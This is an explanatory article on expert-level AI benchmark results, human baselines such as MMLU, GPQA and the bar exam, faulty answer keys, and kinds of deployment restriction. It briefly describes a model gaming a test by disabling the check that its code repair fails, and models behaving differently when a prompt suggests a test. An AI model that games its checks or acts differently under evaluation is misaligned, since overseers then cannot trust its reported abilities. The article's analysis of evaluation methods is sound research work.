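# Expert-level AI test results in the 2020s and the debate over restricting deployment

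## How AI systems are tested and how their release is restricted

Expert-level AI test results are scores that artificial intelligence systems achieve on tests of graduate or professional expertise. Since 2020, AI systems have passed many such tests, in subjects that include law, medicine, science and programming. People who want to restrict an AI model's release before it has harmed anyone cite these results as evidence that it could cause harm. Others reply that a test score is weak evidence of danger and that restrictions also burden honest users.

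Most of the debate concerns frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, defines these as the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on large datasets and used for many applications. The models that the term covers change over time, since last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, accepts the amount of computing used in training as a workable proxy for the frontier, but wants definitions to focus on capability and to change as the models do.

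### A benchmark run, step by step

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators use it to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Before running one, they must settle a protocol that specifies which tasks to include, how to word them for the model, how to query it and how to score its output, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which nine countries and the European Union develop shared ways of testing AI.

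Here is an invented task.

> A woman is healthy. Each of her parents carries one faulty copy of a gene that causes a disease only in people with two faulty copies. Her husband also carries one faulty copy. What is the chance that the couple's first child has the disease?
>
> (A) 1/8  (B) 1/6  (C) 1/4  (D) 1/3

The answer is B. The woman is healthy, so she does not have two faulty copies. Of the three equally likely combinations that remain, two make her a carrier. Two carriers have a one in four chance of having an affected child, so the probability is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. Answer A comes from mistakenly putting her chance of being a carrier at one half. Real expert-level questions are harder than this, but many have the same form, such as the 198 in GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions.

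The evaluator's software first puts the question into a prompt, the text that the model receives. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI compares the prompts that several software packages use for GPQA-Diamond. One prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, another also specifies a fixed format for the last line, and a third calls for only the letter of the right option. The packages also have different default temperatures, ranging from 0 to 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model selects each next word.

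The harness, which many researchers call a "scaffold", is the software that gives the model tools, memory and attempts during the test. For the genetics question, it might only provide a calculator. It does much more in a longer task, such as repairing a fault in a large program. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes the steps. The harness assembles the prompt from the task, a list of available tools and the record of earlier steps. It then sorts the model's output into final answers, requests to use a tool, and malformed text. It passes on the requests, handles errors, compresses the record as it grows, and stops after some number of steps. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, although it is usually published under the model's name alone. *Messier* (2026), a collection of records from many such tests, uses the word "agent" only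 for the model and harness together.

Models do not give the same answer every time, even at temperature 0, so evaluators ask them each question repeatedly. The score then depends on how evaluators combine the attempts. Suppose a model answers a genetics question ten times, giving the correct answer, B, three times, A six times and C once. Its average score is 0.3. A majority vote picks A, which scores 0. Under pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts (here ten) succeeds, the model scores 1.

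If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of passing under pass@k, which requires at least one of *k* attempts to succeed, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This rule is poorly suited to multiple choice, because random guessing among four options will pass within ten attempts about 94% of the time. It makes more sense for programming, where a user can often check each attempt and keep the one that works.

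The genetics question is easy to score. A program can search the model's reply for the letter, or it can skip the written reply and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the four options. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes the second method as standard for models early in training, which could not always answer in a clean format. Evaluators grade computer code by running a suite of tests on it. A legal memo or a research plan has no single right answer, so evaluators often have another language model grade it using a rubric, a list of criteria for each mark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check a sample of these grades against human judgement. It also warns that automatic grading creates pressure to test what a machine can score, at the expense of what the evaluator wanted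 to know.

The main score reported for a test is usually an average over all tasks, and news reports tend to omit its margin of error. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so two models that score five points apart may well be equally good.

Evaluators who want to measure the most that a model can do also look for prompts and settings that improve its results, a practice called capability elicitation. They need to use one set of questions for this search and a separate, unused set for the score they report, or the score will overstate the model's ability. They also have to record whether the model's safeguards were on, because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly.

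A score of 60% means little without a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same tasks. The baseline depends heavily on who those people were. Practising genetic counsellors, for example, would set a very different baseline for the question above than passers-by would. Every claim that a model is "expert-level" rests on a comparison with a human baseline.

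A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) considers the usual design of reasoning tests obsolete because of saturation. Such tests use only text, are easy to grade, and can be solved by human experts within several hours.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. If the data included a web page with the genetics question and its solution, the model may answer B even if it cannot reason about inheritance. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk. For instance, Defense One (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set up a voluntary service that tests models on blind data.

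### Kinds of deployment restriction

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system, to fully open, where anyone may download every component. A deployment restriction limits who may use a model, for what, or when, making it more closed than it would otherwise be. Both developers and governments impose these restrictions.

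The mildest restriction keeps the model available to the public but limits what it will do. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that block dangerous prompts or answers. These safeguards let most users work without interruption, but determined users look for wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past them.

Under vetted access, the developer chooses which people or organisations may use a model, and it can revoke their access as long as the model runs on its own servers. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading US developers, have run such programmes for cyber security under the names Project Glasswing and Daybreak, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Vetting does not keep out all unapproved users because, as Solaiman points out, the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their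 screens or passwords.

In a staged release, the developer widens access or moves to stronger versions step by step, watching for misuse between steps. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. OpenAI later offered GPT-3 only through an API, a connection to a model on the developer's own computers. One reason it gave was that it could broaden API access over time, but could not adjust an open release that turned out to have harmful applications. A staged release is stricter than vetted access in one respect, since the most capable version may at first reach nobody outside the company, but it is less restrictive overall than a permanent vetting programme if it opens to the public within a month.

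A developer can delay a finished model's release to all outside users until, for example, the developer has better safeguards or the makers of vulnerable software have fixed their products. During the delay, the model neither harms nor benefits outsiders, and independent researchers cannot examine it.

A government can order the withdrawal of a model that people already use. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate", according to the Commission's *Article 93*. This power dates from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. Governments may also use older laws. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic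 then switched both off for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department lifted the order before the end of the month.

A legal ban is the strictest restriction. It forbids all developers in advance from releasing a whole class of models, so officials need not build a case against each one. A licensing law is less strict and forbids release unless the government approves. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the US Congress had enacted no prohibitions on AI by June 2025. Proposals have multiplied since, though most would let officials act against particular models. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* mentions two in Congress, a House bill on ordering shutdowns and a Senate plan to let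 the government block unsafe releases. California's state government proposed emergency halts in November 2026, but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding until the legislature approves them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes a new federal framework as effectively a licensing system, whose text the administration had not published by mid-October.

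Most of these measures are ineffective for open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's trained parameters, anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it, including by removing its safeguards. A later order can stop the developer from offering the model but cannot recall copies already downloaded, so the main chance to restrict it is before publication.

Unlike these measures, limits on training apply before a model exists, so they can take effect without anyone testing or even naming one. A US rule of November 2026, for example, sets licence requirements meant to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the rule could delay those companies' next models.

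A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally to write code or run experiments. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines the EU's phrase "making available on the market" as supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, which does not clearly cover a model used only internally. Orders can also restrict internal use, however. DW reported that the American order of June 2026 also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Keeping a model from the public addresses misuse by the public, but it does not reduce the danger of theft or of what the model itself does while working for its developer.

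### From a score to a restriction

An argument that starts from a test result and ends in a restriction makes five claims:

1. The model reached a certain score.
2. It did so because it has the ability that the test's makers meant to measure.
3. It has this ability outside the test too, on real tasks and with real users.
4. With this ability, the model makes serious harm more likely.
5. A restriction on its release would reduce the harm by enough to justify the costs.

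A high score does not prove that a model has the ability being tested. The score may come from contamination, faulty questions or a loophole. A model exploits a loophole when, for example, it looks up the answers on the internet or, if asked to repair a program, disables the check that its repair fails. Evaluators use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A model may also have the ability but score low because the evaluators chose a poor prompt or a weak harness.

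AI test results may not hold in real use, a problem of external validity. Real problems are usually less tidy and complete than test questions, and models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of benchmark results alone to reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* likewise states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

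Even a real ability is not necessarily dangerous. A model that knows as much about viruses as a virologist adds to the danger only if it helps someone with bad intentions get further than they would without it, an effect called uplift. That person must also be able to overcome the remaining obstacles, such as the need for materials, equipment and practical skill. The danger from a model that can act on its own depends on what it would do and what could stop it.

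Someone who accepts the score, and who is 80% sure of each of claims 2 to 4 given the ones before it, should be only about 51% sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Restriction could still be justified, because people take precautions against disasters far less likely than that, and a model may be dangerous for reasons that no benchmark detected.

Claim 5 is partly a value judgement, because it weighs harm to some people against losses to others, such as a security team that cannot use the model to find its own weak points or a laboratory that waits a year for a research tool. It also depends on the alternatives, since withholding one model achieves little if people can download an equally capable open-weight model. The claim has to be made for a particular restriction, because evidence that justifies a filter on questions about growing viruses may be far too weak to justify a ban on the model.

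## What "expert-level" means and who the experts are

People often call an AI system "expert-level" without saying which experts or tasks they mean. They also use the label for at least five different achievements, and a system can manage one while failing at the others.

### Five meanings of the label

Suppose twenty genetic counsellors, who advise families about inherited disease, take a 100-question exam. They average 70, and the best of them gets 88. An AI system built for genetic counselling gets 80, so it has beaten the average expert but not the best one.

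Beating the best experts is a harder standard, though how much harder depends on how many experts took part. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in experimental research, uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline. Its makers recruited 24 people with research experience related to their tasks and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task. If only two did, and they were typical of their field, the better one would on average outperform about two thirds of that field, which is well short of its leaders. Recruiting more people raises the standard, but the result then depends on one person's performance. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

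Now suppose the company improves its system until it scores 90, then has it write letters explaining test results to families. Counsellors who compare these letters with their colleagues', without knowing which are which, may still prefer their colleagues' because the system's letters don't mention that a cousin should also take the test. Producing work that experts judge as good as their own is a different achievement from scoring high on an exam. The verdict also depends on who the judges are and what instructions they receive, which researchers often don't report. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how computational linguistics papers from 2023 to 2025 report human judgements of longer machine-written texts, and found that many omit important details, even though it gave papers credit for providing any information at all.

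A system that writes excellent letters may be unable to finish a long case. A counsellor might spend two days on one family, requesting records from three hospitals, noticing that two of them disagree about a grandfather's diagnosis, and ordering a new laboratory test. The system might do the first hour's work well and then lose track of the case. Researchers measure this ability by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take to do the work. A system with a two-day horizon at 50% fails at half of its two-day tasks, a rate no clinic would accept from a counsellor. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) consider working time more meaningful than most benchmark comparisons, but they point out that the people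 who supply the times are a very specific and biased sample.

"Expert-level" can also describe help that lets a novice do what an expert does. Uplift studies measure this by comparing people who have the AI system with people who have only existing tools such as internet search, often in a randomised trial (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). A midwife with no training in genetics who uses the counselling system may not think to mention that the parents are cousins, so even a system that handles complete case files perfectly could give her the wrong risk estimate. Conversely, a system that scores only 60 on the exam might let her do most of a counsellor's routine work if it asks her the right questions.

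Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, observe that tests for bioweapon misuse in effect test a person and an AI system working together, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks. They also cite an experiment on creative work in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when the model wrote for them.

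A system can achieve any of these without working the way an expert does. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also make similar errors and are unsure about similar things. An expert-level system that is not human-like may fail on a question that no expert would miss, so its average score is a poor guide to which questions it will get wrong.

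Ying and colleagues also found that on some tests the official answers often differ from the answers people give. They gave questions from nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, humour and moral judgement, to 117 people, who agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scored 90% on that test would have matched the people who wrote the answer key much better than it matched people in general.

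### MMLU and its estimated experts

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark from 2020 with 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported that workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their figure for experts was 89.8%.

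The 89.8% expert score is an estimate, not a result that any group of experts achieved. Students had collected the benchmark's questions from free online sources, including practice questions for professional exams. Where possible, the researchers used the 95th-percentile score among people who took the real exams, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such figure, they made what they call an educated guess. They then combined these figures into one for the whole benchmark.

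The paper discloses this method, but the result describes a person in the top 5% in dozens of subjects at once, and no such person exists. It also describes exam candidates. A medical student can get an outstanding licensing score before becoming an experienced doctor, and a doctor who has spent twenty years in one specialty might do worse on the same exam. In subjects such as elementary mathematics, it is unclear who would count as an expert.

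These doubts mattered little in 2020, when the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%. By late 2024, leading models scored around 90%, according to Romero and colleagues. At that score the doubts matter a great deal, because if the guesses were off by two points on average, a model could be above or below expert level.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, is half multiple choice and half essays, and is scored out of 400. In 2023 researchers from Stanford's CodeX centre and the legal technology company Casetext gave the exam to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It passed, and Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) put its score in the 90th percentile. OpenAI advertised a result in the top 10% of test takers.

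Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the percentile. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for its figure. The researchers who ran the test had mentioned a percentile only in a footnote, which referred to a chart from "a recent exam administration". Martínez found that a chart from the Illinois exam of February 2019 gives roughly the 90th percentile. However, most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, there were 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers.

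Martínez then compared the same GPT-4 score, 298 points, with other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez estimates that about 62% of first-time takers score below 298 and about 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 therefore beats (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or about 45%, of those who pass. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its conversion table matches that percentile to a score of 300.

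The 15th percentile for essays is probably too low and is better read as a lower limit. To calculate it, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, as if they had all failed the exam. Some of them passed because they did well on the multiple-choice half, and counting them would raise GPT-4's percentile. Martínez expects the errors on the two halves to cancel out, but removing the weakest scorers from each half lowers GPT-4's percentile on both.

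There are also doubts about the essay score itself. Bar exam graders use a detailed rubric, train together and mark essays without knowing who wrote them. Some of the researchers marked GPT-4's essays themselves. They were lawyers but did not report any training in bar exam grading. They compared the essays with sample answers from Maryland whose scores are unknown, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's.

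When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, against 75.7% originally. The score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. Among people who passed the exam, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on the multiple-choice half.

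The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Still, the top 10% claim depends on an unusually weak comparison group. Most of the "test takers" had failed the exam before, which few readers would have guessed. The claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer. GPT-4 earned 158 points on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 112 out of 200 on the essays to reach 270, and Martínez estimates that fewer than one in twenty first-time takers score that low. Even so, a pass does not show that GPT-4 could practise law. As Martínez notes, the exam covers general legal principles instead of any particular state's law, and multiple-choice questions bear little resemblance to a lawyer's work.

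### GPQA and its PhD-level experts

GPQA is a science benchmark released in November 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its four-option questions, which they intended to be hard to answer with a search engine. The benchmark's makers then paid two other experts from the same field and three non-experts who could use the web to try each question. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes the experts as having or working towards PhDs in the relevant field and the non-experts as highly skilled.

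One of GPQA's makers wrote in a post on an NYU website that the experts earned almost $100 an hour on average and that the whole dataset cost about $120,000. The post gives a rough breakdown of 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 minutes for each expert's attempt and 20 minutes for each non-expert's. It counts the non-experts' time as expert time too, which suggests that they were far from random members of the public. The non-experts actually spent over 35 minutes per question on average, partly because large bonuses rewarded correct answers. Recruitment was difficult because most people with deep expertise already have good jobs and are not looking for extra income.

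The non-experts scored 34%, only nine points better than guessing. The experts scored 65%, though many accounts also mention 74%. The NYU post explains that the experts disagreed with the question writers' answers 35% of the time. In a quarter of these cases they later described a mistake of their own, and adding these cases to the 65% gives about 74%. The higher figure is therefore an estimate of how often experts agree on an answer once they have noticed their slips, not a score they achieved on the test. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* instead describes it as the experts' accuracy after removing flawed questions, an example of how easily a baseline's meaning changes when other researchers repeat it.

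The 65% also applies to all the questions collected, whereas most evaluations of AI models use only the GPQA-Diamond subset. Questions were included in that subset largely because both experts had answered them correctly and most non-experts had not. The original experts would therefore score very high on it and the original non-experts very low, even if both groups had been partly lucky, so a fair comparison requires testing new experts and non-experts.

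OpenAI uses an expert baseline of 70% for GPQA, and Romero and colleagues also give about 70% for GPQA-Diamond. A model that scored 72% would be above an expert baseline of 65% or 70% but below one of 74%.

### "PhD-level" as a slogan

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that using the model felt like talking to "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his company's model Grok "better than PhD level in everything".

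Altman named no tasks and no score in these remarks, so no test result could confirm or refute them. He was describing what a conversation feels like, and a non-expert may find it hard to tell an expert's answer from a fluent wrong one. The phrase "in any topic" also makes the comparison odd, because people earn a PhD for original research in a narrow field, and GPQA's non-experts show how badly skilled people can do outside their own. A model that was PhD-level in every subject would have broader expertise than any human. But answering four-option questions is only a small part of what someone with a PhD can do, so even a very high GPQA score would not justify the slogan.

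One critic, the philosopher Carissa Véliz, told the BBC that the claims might be mostly marketing. Another, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that more capable models made comprehensive regulation more urgent.

### When a lead over the experts may be chance

A small lead over well-chosen experts, like a small gap between two models, may be due to chance. Suppose a model answers 75% of a 198-question test correctly and experts answer 70%. If the two results are independent samples, the standard errors are:

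- for the model, √(0.75 × 0.25 / 198), or about 3.1 percentage points
- for the experts, √(0.70 × 0.30 / 198), or about 3.3 points
- for the difference between them, √(3.1² + 3.3²), or about 4.5 points

The model's five-point lead is only 1.1 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from the experts being about 4 points better to the model being about 14 points better. If the two were equally good, a gap of at least five points in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time. This is therefore weak evidence that the model is better than the experts.

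It is also weak evidence that they are equal, since a 14-point lead is consistent with the same data. The test would need about 610 questions to distinguish a true five-point lead from zero at the usual 95% level.

The assumption of independence matters too. The model and the experts usually answer the same questions, and questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other. In that case, only the questions on which they differ help show which is better. Suppose the model gets 149 questions right and a single expert gets 139. If the model alone is right on 20 questions and the expert alone on 10, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, and the lead falls slightly short of the usual threshold. If those numbers are 14 and 4, the standard error is about 2.1 points, and the lead exceeds the threshold. The scores are the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell which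 is true unless the evaluators publish the answers question by question.

The calculation also leaves out the error from the choice of experts. If evaluators recruit five experts from a field where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that choice alone adds a standard error of about 4.5 points. Recruiting more experts, rather than adding questions, would reduce this error.

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists leading scores of about 95% in September 2026. That would put the best models about seven standard errors above experts at 70%, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap. Statistical precision does not, however, correct for experts who were badly chosen or had too little time.

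### What researchers should report about human baselines

In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers produce these comparisons. They reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, derived recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline, and applied them as a checklist to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, despite frequent claims of "super-human" performance.

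Romero, Wei and colleagues name three common faults that the review documented. One is testing small groups or whoever was easy to recruit, such as students and colleagues. Another is giving people and models different questions, which can make either side look better if its set was easier. Many studies also report no margin of error for the human score, so readers cannot do even the simple calculation above.

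Researchers can use the checklist to plan a new baseline as well as to criticise an old one, but following it can be costly. GPQA's makers paid for about two hours of expert time per question, and a study with more experts or longer attempts would need a larger budget or fewer questions. A rough baseline may be good enough for a test that only tracks progress from one model to the next, but a test meant to justify withholding a model from the public needs a better one.

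*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, includes a score for how they report human performance. A benchmark gets 0 points if it omits human performance without explanation, 5 if it mentions the subject only in passing, 10 if it gives a figure without its origin, and 15 if it gives a figure and explains how the benchmark's makers obtained it. The explanation should say whether the people tested were average or expert.

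STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out how developers' reports on new models should describe benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities that could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, a report with a human baseline should describe who the participants were, how the evaluators recruited them and how the evaluators obtained the human performance. It should also give the participants' scores and explain any differences between their test and the model's. A report without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of comparison.

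STREAM also calls for developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. Doing so before the test makes it harder to switch the comparison from average experts to the best experts after seeing an alarming score. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give an independent body any details that could help an attacker, and that the body confirm in the report that it has seen them.

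*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found noticeable gaps. Weak points across the industry included example questions and details of how evaluators had prompted the models. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could use an unsuitable group of experts and still comply by describing them in the report, though the description would let readers see the problem.

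### Comparing AI with the whole population

More radically, Romero and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with the whole world's population instead of with a different group for each test. Their scale gives a question the level *L* = −log_*B*(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and *B* is a base they fit separately for each ability. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A model's level then means the same thing on every benchmark.

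Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population on these questions. The researchers use existing tests with known human results, including the international school studies PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model each question, the share of participants who answered it correctly and a description of those participants, and have it estimate how the rest of the world would do. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of smaller groups within it, and the best version made only small errors. The extrapolation from the full sample to the whole world has no such check. The researchers' early results suggest that current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

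Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a narrower comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. Evaluators would then calculate what percentage of them the system outperforms in each of ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition.

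Both proposals would make "human-level" much clearer, but they are less useful for "expert-level", because a question that few people can answer is not necessarily difficult. Very few people can work out the inheritance risk in a complicated family tree, mainly because very few have studied how. A question that one person in ten thousand can answer might be routine for every genetic counsellor. A sample of a hundred ordinary adults may also contain no virologists, so a system could outperform 99 of them on virology questions and still do worse than an average virologist.

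## Exam-style tests: rising scores and faulty questions

An AI system's score can mislead even when the human baseline is sound. Scores on eight widely cited tests have risen very quickly since 2020, but researchers have found serious faults in several of the tests. Some faults made AI systems look better than they were, and others worse.

### The record, test by test

In 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. By early 2025 leading models scored over 90%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced a harder replacement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found errors in the official answers to 6.5% of MMLU's questions. A model that always gave the right answer would therefore score only about 93.5%, which leaves little room to compare models already above 90%.

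When GPQA, a graduate-level science test, was released in November 2023, the best model scored 39%. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7% in December 2024, and leading scores on the Diamond subset are now about 95%. GPQA's questions have proved more reliable than those of most tests. Margondai and colleagues cite an audit by Epoch AI that found the large majority of the Diamond questions valid. The test's main problem is saturation. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists GPQA Diamond among the "legacy evaluations" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

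Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, written by nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew. Its makers intended it to be the last broad academic test with short, checkable answers. In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 scored 8% and GPT-4o scored 2.7%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). By January 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the newest score, 74.2%, which Anthropic itself reported for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools.

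FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. When Tier 4, the most difficult part, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for its new model GPT-6 Astra. The current version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and a model that missed only one of the 41 private problems would score 98%.

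SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro test programming. Each task comes from a real change to an existing program, such as a bug fix. Margondai and colleagues cite a gain on SWE-bench of 67.3 percentage points in one year. Progress on Verified then slowed, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. On Pro, which has longer tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

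The ARC-AGI tests require no specialist knowledge, but they are relevant to claims of expert-level ability because they test whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems, which a high exam score does not establish. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, taking a median of 2.2 minutes. Leading AI systems scored under 5% when it was released in 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

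ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. When the test launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

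| Test | Early score | Latest score found | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | over 90% (2025) | errors in 6.5% of official answers |
| GPQA | 39% (2023) | about 95% on Diamond (September 2026) | saturation |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (November 2026, Anthropic's figure) | many doubtful answers in chemistry and biology |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025, original version) | 98% (September 2026, OpenAI's figure) | errors in 19 of the original 50 problems |
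| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (about August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) | contamination and faulty graders |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) | about 30% of tasks broken |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) | near saturation |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | score depends heavily on the harness |

### Wrong answer keys

When the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, looked for such errors in the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own AI agent and some independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. Whether the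 remaining 20% or so were correct depended on how one interpreted the question.

An official answer that contradicts published papers is not necessarily wrong, since papers also contain mistakes. But the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the organisers later offered rewards for finding errors and removed the errors that people correctly flagged, but many doubtful answers remained.

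The makers also selected questions in a way that raised the share with wrong official answers. They tried every question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model gave the official answer. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models can answer 90% of the sound questions. The filter removes 855 of the 950 sound questions and leaves 95. It removes almost none of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the remaining questions (50 of 145) are then faulty, up from 5% of those submitted.

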